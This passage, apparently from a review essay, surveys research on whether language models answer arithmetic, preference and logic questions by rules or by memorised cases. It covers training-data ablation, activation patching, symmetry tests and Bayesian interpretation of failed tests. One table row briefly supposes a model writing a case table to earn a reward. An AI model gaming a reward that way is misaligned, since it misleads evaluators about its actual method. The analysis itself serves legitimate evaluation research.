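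The result rules out less than the paper suggests, because a single ranking can break the inequality if some items are noisier than others. For example, item a could have a score of 2 and a noise of 3, while items b and c have scores of 1 and 0 and a noise of 0.1 each. Under the formula in *Utility Engineering*, the model would choose b over c almost always, but a over b 63 percent of the time and a over c 75 percent of the time. These choices violate the inequality even though the scores rank the items a, b, c. So the shortfalls alone don't refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

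A cycle between majority choices would be stronger evidence, because noise around fixed scores cannot produce one in that model. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Their explanation is that the model draws on several rankings, each consistent on its own. Suppose a model uses the rankings (a, b, c), (b, c, a), and (c, a, b) a third of the time each. It will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two-thirds of the time. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with rankings inside one model in place of voters.

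The researchers compared a single ranking with a mixture of up to five rankings, with some choices made by coin toss. They hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted both models to the rest, and predicted the hidden answers. The mixture did at least as well as the single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and on whom to sacrifice. A mixture is still far smaller than a table of verdicts, since three rankings of 50 items take 150 scores and a table takes 1,225 verdicts, one for each pair. The mixture's success on hidden pairs is evidence against a table of unrelated entries.

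The rankings can look like competing moral views. In the human answers from the Moral Machine, the largest component, with 59 percent of the weight, favors children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 percent, favors doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers on this task, and it matched the largest human component.

But the cities have only one correct order, and four of the seven models needed several rankings there too. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the country, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". A model could be similarly confused about jokes or moral dilemmas, and it would be harder to detect because there is no list of correct answers to check against.

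The separate rankings could also be artifacts of the fitting. The researchers fitted the mixture to answers from all the wordings together, so some of its rankings might reflect particular wordings. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture from noise that affects several items at once, and that they have no independent evidence for the individual rankings. For choices about whom to sacrifice, they estimated 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1, which is close to the maximum of five, and their method was unreliable on artificial data with five rankings.

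A mixture can predict choices better than one ranking does without describing them exactly, so the low mixture counts in the study of moral principles may not contradict the idea. The test in that study allowed any number of rankings, so it covered every mixture that Chawla and colleagues could have fitted, but it required an exact fit, which is hard for a decisive model to achieve. If a model chooses x over y and y over z 99 percent of the time each, it must choose x over z at least 98 percent of the time to fit a mixture, so 97 percent is a failure. Measuring how far each set lies from the nearest mixture would show whether the failures in *Do large language models rank moral values?* were large or trivial.

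### Dollar values that don't add up

A model can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. Suppose its answers put the value of B at $10 more than A, C at $10 more than B, and C at $50 more than A. The ranking is transitive, but the first two differences add up to $20, not $50.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested such amounts in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. One type of question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two.

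If item x is worth U(x) to the person and costs p, while item y is worth U(y) and costs q, the answer to the second question should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

For example, a person gains $50 from a room worth $300 to them and priced at $250, and $80 from a room worth $360 and priced at $280. The second room's price could therefore rise by $30 before the two rooms were equally good deals. This links the two types of question in a known way.

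The researchers asked each of 300 questions 15 times and looked for the dollar values that came closest to reproducing the average answers. No set of values fit the answers of any of the six models, even allowing for random variation. The typical error was between 2 and 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and between 19 and 45 percent for hotels, although the hotel questions had a different design.

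The inconsistency was mostly in the amounts. For GPT-5.5, the two types of question gave significantly different results in 40 of 48 comparisons, but the model clearly favored opposite options in only one. Claude Opus 4.8 had 41 significant differences and 6 clear reversals. A test that recorded only which option each model preferred would have missed most of the inconsistency. Claims that a model values one outcome ten times as much as another need consistent amounts, not just a consistent order.

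Some of the disagreement may come from the questions, because the calculation assumes that the most a person would pay for a room is its full value to them. People also consider what a similar room costs elsewhere, so someone who would get $360 of benefit from a room might refuse to pay more than $300. A model that answered this way would fail the test even though it described the person sensibly. Ford and colleagues suggest putting the same questions to people, which would show how much of the inconsistency is peculiar to models.

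## Removing training cases and inspecting the mechanism

Every test so far changes the question and compares the answers, and a violation often has several possible causes. A researcher with enough access can also change the model's training data or inspect its internal workings.

### Cutting a hole in the training data

A model that answers 47 + 48 by its similarity to 47 + 47 and 46 + 48 should fail if all such neighbors are missing from its training data. Hu and colleagues tested this with an experiment called Leave-Square-Out. They took the sums of two numbers between 0 and 99, about 10,000 in all, and removed a square block of 441 in which both numbers lay between 40 and 60. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the remaining sums and asked it for the missing ones.

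GPT-2 got the missing sums right near the edges of the square but wrong toward the middle. When the researchers instead removed a random 30 percent of the sums, GPT-2 got all of those right, so too little data can't explain the errors. Unfamiliar numbers can't explain them either, because 47 and 48 still appeared in many training sums. GPT-2 did not fail toward the middle of a square only 10 numbers wide, presumably because every sum in it was close to the edge.

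Hu and colleagues also placed squares at random positions and found holes there too. Random placement could be combined with a swap test, because some of the removed sums would still have their mirror images in the training data and others would not. If the model did no better on the sums whose mirror images remained, it wouldn't have learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

When the training examples included written working, column by column, the hole became two triangles. GPT-2 still failed on 47 + 48, but it could now do 42 + 43. The tens column of 47 + 48 is 4 + 4 + 1, and all the examples of that step were inside the removed square. For 42 + 43 the model needed only 4 + 4, which it could learn from the units columns of other sums. In general, it succeeded when every step had appeared somewhere in training and failed otherwise.

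Hu and colleagues count this as case-based reasoning too, since the model could repeat steps it had seen but not work out new ones. But their definition of a rule allows for memorized facts that a reasonable training set can cover. Adding two numbers by columns takes only 200 facts (100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry), and the square happened to contain every example of some of them. A model that fails only where one of these facts is missing looks more like Levesque's Book B with a few missing entries than like Book A.

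Larger models with more pretraining had smaller holes. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on sums in base 9, got 97.5 percent of the missing sums right, compared with almost 100 percent after a random split. Llama-2-7B had no clear hole in base 9 until the researchers replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. So whatever helped Llama with the missing sums in digits did not help it in letters, which fits the results of the relabeling tests. This is weaker evidence that Llama had no rule, because some column facts occurred only inside the square, and Llama may have had no other source for them in letters.

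### Teaching the rule

Hu and colleagues then tried to teach column addition explicitly. Each training question included a short program for adding two numbers, and the solution quoted each line of the program before carrying it out. After training on sums of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91 percent of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40 percent after training on ordinary worked solutions. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 examples to get more than 95 percent of twelve-digit sums right.

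The models that learned this way always picked the right line of the program but sometimes executed it badly, for example by deleting two digits from a list instead of one, as we would expect from a rule with unreliable execution. Quoting the program in the solution mattered much more than having it in the question. The researchers tested these models on longer numbers but not on removed squares, so we don't know whether the training would also have let them solve the cases in those squares.

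Any version of Leave-Square-Out requires training a new model, which may work differently from the one the tester is interested in. The experiment shows what GPT-2 learns without the sums in the removed square, but a model that saw them in training could have learned a more general method because of them. When a company doesn't release its model's training data, as with GPT-3.5, the tester controls only the fine-tuning.

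Researchers can instead remove examples from the prompt, which requires no training. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 base-9 sums that it could rarely solve unaided, along with ten solved examples, five that closely resembled the question and five chosen at random. In all 14 sums they studied, hiding the similar examples reduced accuracy more than hiding the random ones. This shows how the model uses examples for an unfamiliar task, but not how it does ordinary addition.

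### Memorizing wrong sums

Researchers can also add training cases that no rule would produce. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small networks on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5 percent of which had random wrong answers. Each wrong answer differed from the right one in every digit, so a network could reproduce it only by memorizing it.

The network learned to add before it memorized the errors. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the right answer to almost all the sums with wrong labels, although it had never seen those right answers. It started to memorize the wrong labels after about 5,000 steps. By the end, it reproduced nearly all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

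Du and colleagues then checked which first digit the network favored at each layer. On the memorized sums, the second-to-last layer favored the correct digit about half the time and the memorized digit only about 10 percent of the time. The last layer almost always favored the memorized digit. The network was apparently still doing the addition, then replacing the result with the memorized answer.

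One neuron shows how this could work. The training data gave the answer to 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before the network memorized this error, the neuron was active for sums in certain ranges, including 7000 to 9000. Afterwards its pattern was roughly the same, but its activity on 3536 + 4028 had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the earlier activity across a layer of neurons near the end of the network, the memorized errors largely disappeared, and ordinary sums were barely affected.

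A similar result appeared in a task that asked questions about people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Answering correctly requires working out who the mentor is, while a table of memorized answers could omit that step. But erasing the network's information about the mentor also damaged its memorized wrong answers, though less than its right ones.

Du and colleagues did not swap the order of the numbers, but a network like this might well answer 4028 + 3536 correctly and 3536 + 4028 wrongly every time. Such a consistent failure would be good reason to suspect a memorized case, but it would not show that the network lacked a general method for adding. It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models, because the networks were tiny and trained only on this task.

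### Finding the heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the "bag of heuristics" in Llama3-8B. They gave the model 226 − 68, replaced the activity of one part of the network with that part's activity on 21 + 17, and measured how far the probabilities moved away from 158 and toward 38. If replacing a part's activity hardly changes the probabilities, that part contributes little to the answer.

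A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the end of the question, where neurons in the second half of the network produced the answer. When the researchers kept only the important parts and set everything else to its average activity, the model retained 96 percent of its performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer. It needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent of each layer's neurons.

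A program compared each neuron's activity across many pairs of numbers with a list of simple patterns, such as a range of results, a remainder, or two equal numbers. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91 percent matched at least one pattern. On questions that fitted a pattern, switching off all the neurons for that pattern lowered accuracy from 95 percent by an average of 29 points. Accuracy on other questions fell less. The drop was partial mainly because each question activates several kinds of neuron. In Pythia-6.9B, another open model, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose patterns matched the question brought accuracy close to zero.

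This is good evidence that the neurons help cause the answers, but weaker evidence that the model has no algorithm. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 depends on both numbers, so the network must already have combined them in some way. Two neurons, one for results from 150 to 159 and one for results ending in 8, are enough to identify 158. The heuristics could therefore be the last stage of a fairly general procedure. Carrying is essential to the usual algorithm for addition, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether the circuits found so far are what models use to add or only an incidental part of the process.

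Nikankin and colleagues also searched for the important neurons using only questions that the model answered correctly, with numbers small enough to fit in one token. When they later compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones, the wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score. They acknowledge that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently, and that they chose the list of patterns themselves.

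### The same neurons in words and code

If a model solves 12 × 7 in symbols but fails on a word problem with the same product, it may have separate methods for the two formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in three Llama models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. Llama-3-8B got 75 percent of multiplications right in symbols, 65 percent in word problems and 97 percent in Python code, so it often violated the symmetry between formats. Yet many of the same neurons were important in all three formats.

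The researchers then took questions that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

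Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits. Their result shows that the formats share the neurons that produce the answer. But by the layers the researchers copied, those neurons may already carry the answer, so copying their activity could repair a failure whatever its cause, such as an error in interpreting the word problem in much earlier layers. Either way, a violation under reframing doesn't imply a separate table for each format.

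### Looking one digit ahead

Column addition starts at the right, but a language model writes its answer from the left. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 4 only because 7 + 5 produces a carry, which raises the middle column from 9 to 10. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models use only the next column to predict a carry. Under this proposal, the model has enough information for 147 + 293, where the middle digits add up to 13 and must produce a carry. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the last column, which the model doesn't use, and its first digit is a guess.

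The researchers tested this on five sets of 100 sums. The table shows how often three models got the first digit right, in percent.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Carry into the middle column only | 236 + 125 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| Middle digits carry by themselves | 252 + 163 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Middle digits add up to 9, with a carry | 246 + 155 | 77 | 68 | 94 |
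| Middle digits add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71 | 75 | 80 |

The errors occur where the hypothesis predicts them, but pure guessing would produce more of them, since it would be right only about half the time in the last two rows. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model with this heuristic would get 97.4 percent of first digits right overall. Their calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally likely, but 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so the figure should be about 95 percent. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8 percent, above both figures, so it probably gets at least some information from digits further to the right.

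They also intervened in Gemma-2-9B, replacing the activity of the neurons for the tens digit in 347 + 231 with their activity in sums such as 347 + 482, where the tens carry. The probability that the first digit would be 5 fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by almost as much. So these neurons pass a carry to the digit on their left, though the intervention doesn't rule out other carry information reaching that digit. *The Shape of Addition* explains such errors differently, proposing that the model holds a continuous estimate of the carry and sometimes rounds it the wrong way.

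Swapping the numbers would not reveal this heuristic, because 255 + 147 has the same column totals as 147 + 255. A tester who suspects it should choose sums with columns that add up to 9.

Stronger models make similar mistakes on much longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) asked models for sums of up to 100 digits without writing out the steps. Most errors by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were either wrong carries next to a column totaling 9 or 10, or misalignments, where the model shifted one number relative to the other. The wrong carries mostly looked like independent errors.

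The misalignments could explain some of the cases where swapping the numbers changed the answer. In most of the models, the shift nearly always went the same way, as if the first number had extra zeros at the end. A one-place shift turns 555555 + 123456 into 5555550 + 123456, which is 5679006. With the numbers swapped, it gives 1234560 + 555555, which is 1790115. A faulty procedure can therefore give different answers for the two orders without any table of memorized sums.

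### Clock and Pizza

Small networks trained on a single task are easier to understand completely. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that learn to add the way we add hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, but the networks learn addition on a clock with 59 hours. They place the numbers around a circle and then use one of two methods to add them.

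The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the hour. The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers and finds which slice of the circle it falls in. With w as the angle between neighboring hours, the score for a possible answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, and swapping a and b changes neither score. So a swap test can't distinguish the two algorithms, even using the exact scores.

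Another symmetry can distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the sum and the Clock's scores unchanged, but it changes the Pizza's scores because they also depend on a − b. On a 12-hour face, for example, 3 + 3 and 6 + 12 both come to 6. The Pizza is most confident about 3 + 3. For 6 + 12, the numbers are on opposite sides, so their midpoint is the center of the circle, which belongs to no particular slice. Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 33 percent accuracy and three gave 91 percent. A tester who saw only the full network's final answers might never notice the weakness.

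The algorithms also differ in a symmetry that is visible only inside the network. The Pizza uses only the point halfway between the two numbers' points, so moving either number's point slightly has the same effect on the scores. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of one point by those of the other, so the two effects usually differ. Zhong and colleagues measured the similarity of the effects, which was 99 percent for a Pizza network and 33 percent for a Clock network.

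It is debatable whether these are two algorithms or one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the contrast as adding angles versus adding vectors. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out, in different ways, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

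Both algorithms look like rules, but Hu and colleagues found that the same kind of network can fail on the same task when a square of neighboring pairs is removed from the training data. Their networks failed inside the square even though they had seen 92 percent of all pairs, while networks trained on a random 80 percent got all the remaining pairs right. These findings are compatible, because a network can learn a general algorithm when its examples are spread across the whole grid and something less general when they aren't.

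### Two models that write database queries

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to turn inspection into a pass-or-fail test, using a task outside arithmetic. They trained two copies of a small model to translate requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The words in a request could differ from the names in the database, such as "url" for "website" and "safekeeping copy" for "backup". One copy's training examples each included a description of the database, so it could look up the right names. The other copy was trained without these descriptions, so it had to learn which names usually went with which words.

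On new requests, the copy trained with descriptions got 99.1 percent of the names right, and the copy trained without them got 93.5 percent. The researchers then changed a name in the description and applied three checks. The change had to affect which name the model preferred, restoring the original activity in a single layer had to undo most of the effect, and that same layer had to work for many other requests. The copy trained with descriptions passed all three on 76 percent of requests and the other copy on 59 percent, a gap of 17 percentage points compared with 5.6 for accuracy.

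The two models do differ internally, but the case for inspection is weaker than it sounds. The proportion of completely correct queries already separated them, at 94 percent for the first model and 72 percent for the second. Removing the description, a sensitivity test that needs no access to the network, also separated them and reduced the first model's proportion to zero. The second model also passed the checks on most requests, even though it had never had a description to learn from. One reason may be that the first check accepts a change in preference in either direction, including the wrong one. The paper's text and table give different figures for the size of the effect, so 59 against 76 percent is best treated as a rough comparison.

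### What access each method needs

| Method | Access needed | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Removing training cases | Control of the training data and the means to retrain | Whether learning an answer depends on particular cases |
| Removing examples from the prompt | Ordinary use of the model | Which of those examples the answer depends on |
| Reading internal activity | The network's activations | What information is present |
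| Replacing or switching off activity | The ability to change activations during a run | Which parts cause an answer on the inputs tested |

Reading a network's internal activity gives weaker evidence than changing it, because a network may contain information that it never uses. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* notes that earlier work had detected carries inside models without showing that they affect the answer. Most outside testers can neither read nor change the internal activity of closed models, so they have to rely on symmetry tests, sensitivity tests and changes to the prompt.

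With better access to a model, the choice between "table" and "rule" often stops being useful. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes multiplication as a collection of small mappings, each from a few input digits to one digit of the answer. The last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on 7 × 8, so a small table can supply it. The middle digits depend on many more inputs. After training, models got the first and last digits of long products right more than 95 percent of the time, but some of the middle digits only about 10 percent.

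Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses shortcuts instead of an algorithm. But a model that followed the school method unreliably would also do worst on the middle digits, where there are more products to add and more carries, so the pattern fits both explanations. Either way, knowing which digits the model can get right, and from which inputs, is more informative than knowing whether its method counts as a rule. A model with a perfect table for last digits but no reliable way to handle carries will always pass a swap test on the last digit, yet it will be unreliable on the whole product.

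## What a failed test supports

Yan and colleagues conclude from their failed tests that models add by matching patterns and have not learned a robust rule. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, notes that a failure shows a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. Yan and colleagues' conclusion calls for caution because *Addition in Four Movements* reports processing inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct that is more complex than simple pattern matching or memory retrieval.

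### Six explanations to compare

| Explanation | Further observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Case table | Accuracy drops where similar training cases are missing |
| Heuristics | Errors fall on the inputs where a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| Rule with random slips | The two versions disagree no more often than repeats of each version do, and no violation is stable |
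| Rule with a position bias | The same position causes errors on all kinds of input, including sums too large to store |
| Transformation that was not a true symmetry | Readers who haven't seen the model's answers also answer the two versions differently |
| Table written to earn a reward | The model states a general rule when told that its answer must work on new cases |

The last explanation applies only when the model writes out its method, as in the train puzzles. The others can overlap. For example, a heuristic that depends on the size of the first number looks like a position bias until the tester tries a wider range of numbers.

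Sometimes a failure does support a firm conclusion. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models on problems about people standing in a line. Each problem gives facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" in a shuffled order, then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. An early version of the program that generated the problems also listed everyone's names in line order, which gave the answer away. A small Qwen model trained on these problems got at least 99 percent right, even with 2,048 people in the line. When the researchers shuffled the list of names, its accuracy fell to 62 percent, only about 5 points higher than before training.

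Random errors don't explain the failure, because the model was right 99 percent of the time on the unshuffled problems. The order of the names also doesn't affect who stands where. The shuffled problems could be harder, but the model had barely improved on them, so training had mostly taught it to read the answer from the order of the list.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester swaps the numbers in a sum and finds stable violations. Before the test, the tester thought three explanations were equally likely: a case table, a rule with a position bias, and a rule with random slips. The tester puts the chance of finding stable violations at 0.9 under the case table, 0.6 under the rule with a position bias, and 0.05 under the rule with random slips. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by the matching chance and divides each product by the sum of all three, which is 0.517.

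| Explanation | Prior | Chance of stable violations | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case table | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 58% |
| Rule with a position bias | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 39% |
| Rule with random slips | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 3% |

The failure nearly rules out random slips, but it makes the table only one and a half times as likely as the biased rule. The 3 percent for slips is a high estimate, because the figure of 0.05 allows for a mistake in the test itself.

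The 0.9 is the most doubtful number, since a table that holds both orders might produce few stable violations. With 0.4 in its place, the table's probability drops to 38 percent and the biased rule's rises to 57. The example also assumes only three explanations. If the tester adds heuristics and a faulty transformation, each with the same prior as the others and a 0.6 chance of producing stable violations, the table's probability falls from the original 58 percent to 33.

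A second test can distinguish between the explanations much better than the first. The tester could swap the numbers in random twenty-digit sums, which no table of whole sums can cover. Suppose the chance of stable violations on these sums is 0.6 for the biased rule and 0.05 for each of the other explanations. If the violations appear, the probability of the biased rule rises from 39 to 88 percent and that of the table falls to 11 percent. If they don't, the probability of the table rises to 75 percent.

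### Competence and performance

When a model fails a test, its defenders often reply that it has the ability but something kept the ability from showing. This reply relies on Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Performance is how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence by panicking. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers testing language models usually consider only the possibility of good performance without competence.

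One common obstacle is a demand unrelated to the ability being tested. To test whether a model prefers "every child has studied" to "every child have studied", a tester can either ask it to reply with 1 or 2 for the better sentence or compare the probabilities it gives them. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Hu and Frank in which comparing probabilities often gave better results, because it doesn't require the model to judge grammar explicitly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether a model understands false beliefs. A model that can't reply in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability.

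A model can also appear to fail a symmetry test because of the required answer format. Jiang and Zhai allowed only 20 tokens for a yes-or-no answer, and Gemma-4-31B often began to explain its reasoning and reached the limit before answering. With 128 people in the line, this happened on 29 percent of the original problems and 84 percent of the reworded ones. On lines of up to 128 people, the answers it did give were 93 to 100 percent correct. Counting the missing answers as wrong would make the rewording seem to destroy the model's ability to solve these problems, when it hardly affected that ability.

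A model can also fail a symmetry test because its computation is limited. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both wordings of a problem 79.2 percent of the time without reasoning and 99.4 percent of the time at high reasoning effort.

Memorized answers can also interfere with a working method. Millière and Rathkopf point to small networks that learned a general way to add on a clock but kept getting new sums wrong until they lost the answers they had memorized earlier. The wrong sums that Du and colleagues planted in their training data had a similar effect. In such cases the table and the rule are both present, so the Bayesian example is too simple in treating them as alternatives.

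### When the excuse is a good one

The claim that a model has an ability but some obstacle hid it explains a failed test only if we can predict from the obstacle which questions the model will get wrong. Without that requirement, the same claim could be made about any failure.

A dispute about analogies shows what such a prediction could look like. Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?", where the answer is MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell then gave models the same sort of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse, which led Lewis and Mitchell to conclude that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the model to count positions, which it does badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

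If counting is the obstacle, models should also fail when asked only to count positions in the shuffled alphabet, and they should make more mistakes when the puzzle needs more steps. Help with only the counting should remove most of the errors, but it has to leave the rest of the task to the model, since a model that passes a sum to a calculator hasn't shown that it can add. If models do just as badly on shuffled puzzles that need no counting, then counting doesn't explain the failures.

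In Jiang and Zhai's results, one obstacle, a bias toward "yes", predicts errors well. When they replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original wording fell from 93 to 71 percent. It answered "yes" 78 percent of the time, although "yes" was correct for only half the questions, so it must have got about 99 percent of the "yes" questions right and only 43 percent of the "no" questions. A model that knew nothing about the line and said "yes" equally often would have scored 78 and 22 percent. GPT-4.1 therefore had information about the order, and almost all its errors were "yes" answers to "no" questions, as a bias toward "yes" would produce.

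This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 worked its way along the line, because, as Jiang and Zhai point out, one fact is enough to answer the question. If the person asked about is at one end, the only fact that mentions them shows which end it is.

Random slips are a poor explanation for GPT-4.1's errors with "in front of" and "behind". When the model received an identical prompt again, its two answers agreed 96.4 percent of the time. Shuffling the facts lowered agreement to 92.6 percent, and both shuffling and rewording every fact ("Bob is behind Amy") lowered it to 79.7 percent. Accuracy fell from 93 to 84 percent with the rewording, which slips that were equally likely in both wordings could not explain.

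A more demanding test applies an explanation to a new kind of problem. Baeumel and colleagues had proposed that models use only the next column to predict a carry, so they have to guess when two middle digits add up to 9. With four numbers, the last column can carry as much as 3, so the model should have to guess whenever the middle digits have a total ending in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the middle digits total 28, so the answer could start with 8 or 9 depending on the carry from the last column. This should happen in 30 percent of sums of four numbers, compared with 10 percent for two. If half of the guesses are right, accuracy on the first digit should fall from 95 to 85 percent.

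Baeumel and colleagues report that Mistral and Gemma got worse as they had more numbers to add, which is consistent with the heuristic. One could also describe these models as having a rule for addition but trouble looking ahead. Both descriptions predict the same errors when a model has to write the first digit immediately. If the model could work from right to left, only a model with the rule should get the carries right.

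Regular errors can be evidence of a procedure even when nobody knows what the procedure is. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that a model always got the fourth digit wrong on one group of sums, and that the number of carries made no clear difference. The paper takes this as a sign of an underlying algorithm, because a model that matched each sum to similar ones would be unlikely to miss the same digit every time. That seems right, although the algorithm is evidently incorrect for those sums.

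Jiang and Zhai use "competence" more strictly than Millière and Rathkopf do, requiring a model to answer every problem of a given kind correctly in every equivalent wording. By this standard, a person who makes one mistake in a thousand sums isn't competent at addition. The standard is useful for deciding how far to rely on a model. But a table, a biased rule and an unreliable rule can all fail it, so a failure doesn't identify its internal cause, as Jiang and Zhai accept.

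### Order effects in people

In mainland China, children memorize only half of the multiplication table. They recite "three seven twenty-one", with the smaller number first, and learn no separate entry for seven times three. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, in *Mental representations of arithmetic facts*, gave single-digit problems to 32 university students in Beijing. The students took longer over products with the larger number first, such as 7 × 3, than over the same products in the memorized order. They made few mistakes in either order. Zhou and colleagues think the students turned 7 × 3 into 3 × 7 before retrieving the answer, and recordings of the students' eye movements are consistent with this.

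If so, the students have memorized a table of cases with one order missing, and they use the rule that order doesn't matter to find the right entry. The delay is evidence that they have a table, but not that they lack the rule.

What people memorized also predicts some of the differences between groups. In Hong Kong and Macao, people learn the table in both orders, and an earlier study of brain activity did not find in them the response to larger-first products that it found in mainland Chinese. Italian children fit this pattern less well. They also learn the whole table, but they answer 7 × 5 faster than 5 × 7, perhaps because they think of multiplication as repeated addition. For addition, two earlier studies found that the order of the numbers changed response times by only 8 and 9 milliseconds, and Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference.

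A delay is a much milder effect than a wrong answer. The closest equivalent in a language model is a lower probability for the right answer in one order, which doesn't necessarily change the model's answer.

People can also follow a procedure without using the symmetry behind it. Patel, Jacobs and Gelman (2011), in *Memorizing Mathematics*, studied whether adults took advantage of the order of the numbers in long multiplication. The adults calculated accurately with whatever layout they chose but were poor at choosing the layout.

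### What reading in sequence can do

In most language models, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In 47 + 38, the network processes 47 without any information about 38, but it can use 47 when it processes 38. Swapping the numbers reverses their roles. Training can teach a network to compensate, but if it does so imperfectly, the order can affect the answer even if the network has memorized no sums.

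Probability theory gives a standard for how much the order of reading should matter. For two words x and y in fixed places in a sentence,

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

The same holds for longer texts. *Backwards Compatible* (Luo and Love, 2025) explains that the probability of "The cat sat on the mat" must be the same whether one calculates it forward from the first word, backward from the last, or in a shuffled order. A set of models that had learned the true probabilities would therefore assign a text the same probability in every reading order.

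Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested this by training 27 GPT-2 models on the same neuroscience papers, some with the text running forward, some backward, and some in a fixed shuffled order. Nearly the same passages were hard to predict for the forward and backward models (correlation above 0.99), though the forward models consistently did slightly better. The shuffled models did much worse. Luo and colleagues trace the differences to attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The forward and backward models gave more weight to tokens that were very near or very far away. Reversing a text keeps neighboring words together, while shuffling separates them, which may be why shuffling did more damage.

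These results show that reading order can affect what a network learns from identical text, but not that it caused any particular failure on swapped sums. Luo and colleagues compared separate models on the same text. A swap test gives one model two different texts, and probability theory doesn't require its answers to them to match. If people made more mistakes when they wrote 38 + 47 than when they wrote 47 + 38, a perfect model of their writing would make more mistakes in that order too.

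The direction of training can matter much more for stored facts. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) explains why a model that has learned to produce the end of a sentence from its beginning may be unable to produce the beginning from the end. The fact is in the training data, but the model was trained to retrieve it in only one direction.

### How far a failure reaches

A failed test is evidence about one model, answering in one way, on one range of inputs. When Bie and colleagues tested models on sums of up to 100 digits, accuracy on the longer sums fell well below 100 percent for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. They conclude that current designs, data and training methods are not enough for a model to learn accurate addition. Their results support this for long sums done without written steps, but don't show how the same models would do if they could work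 through each column in writing.

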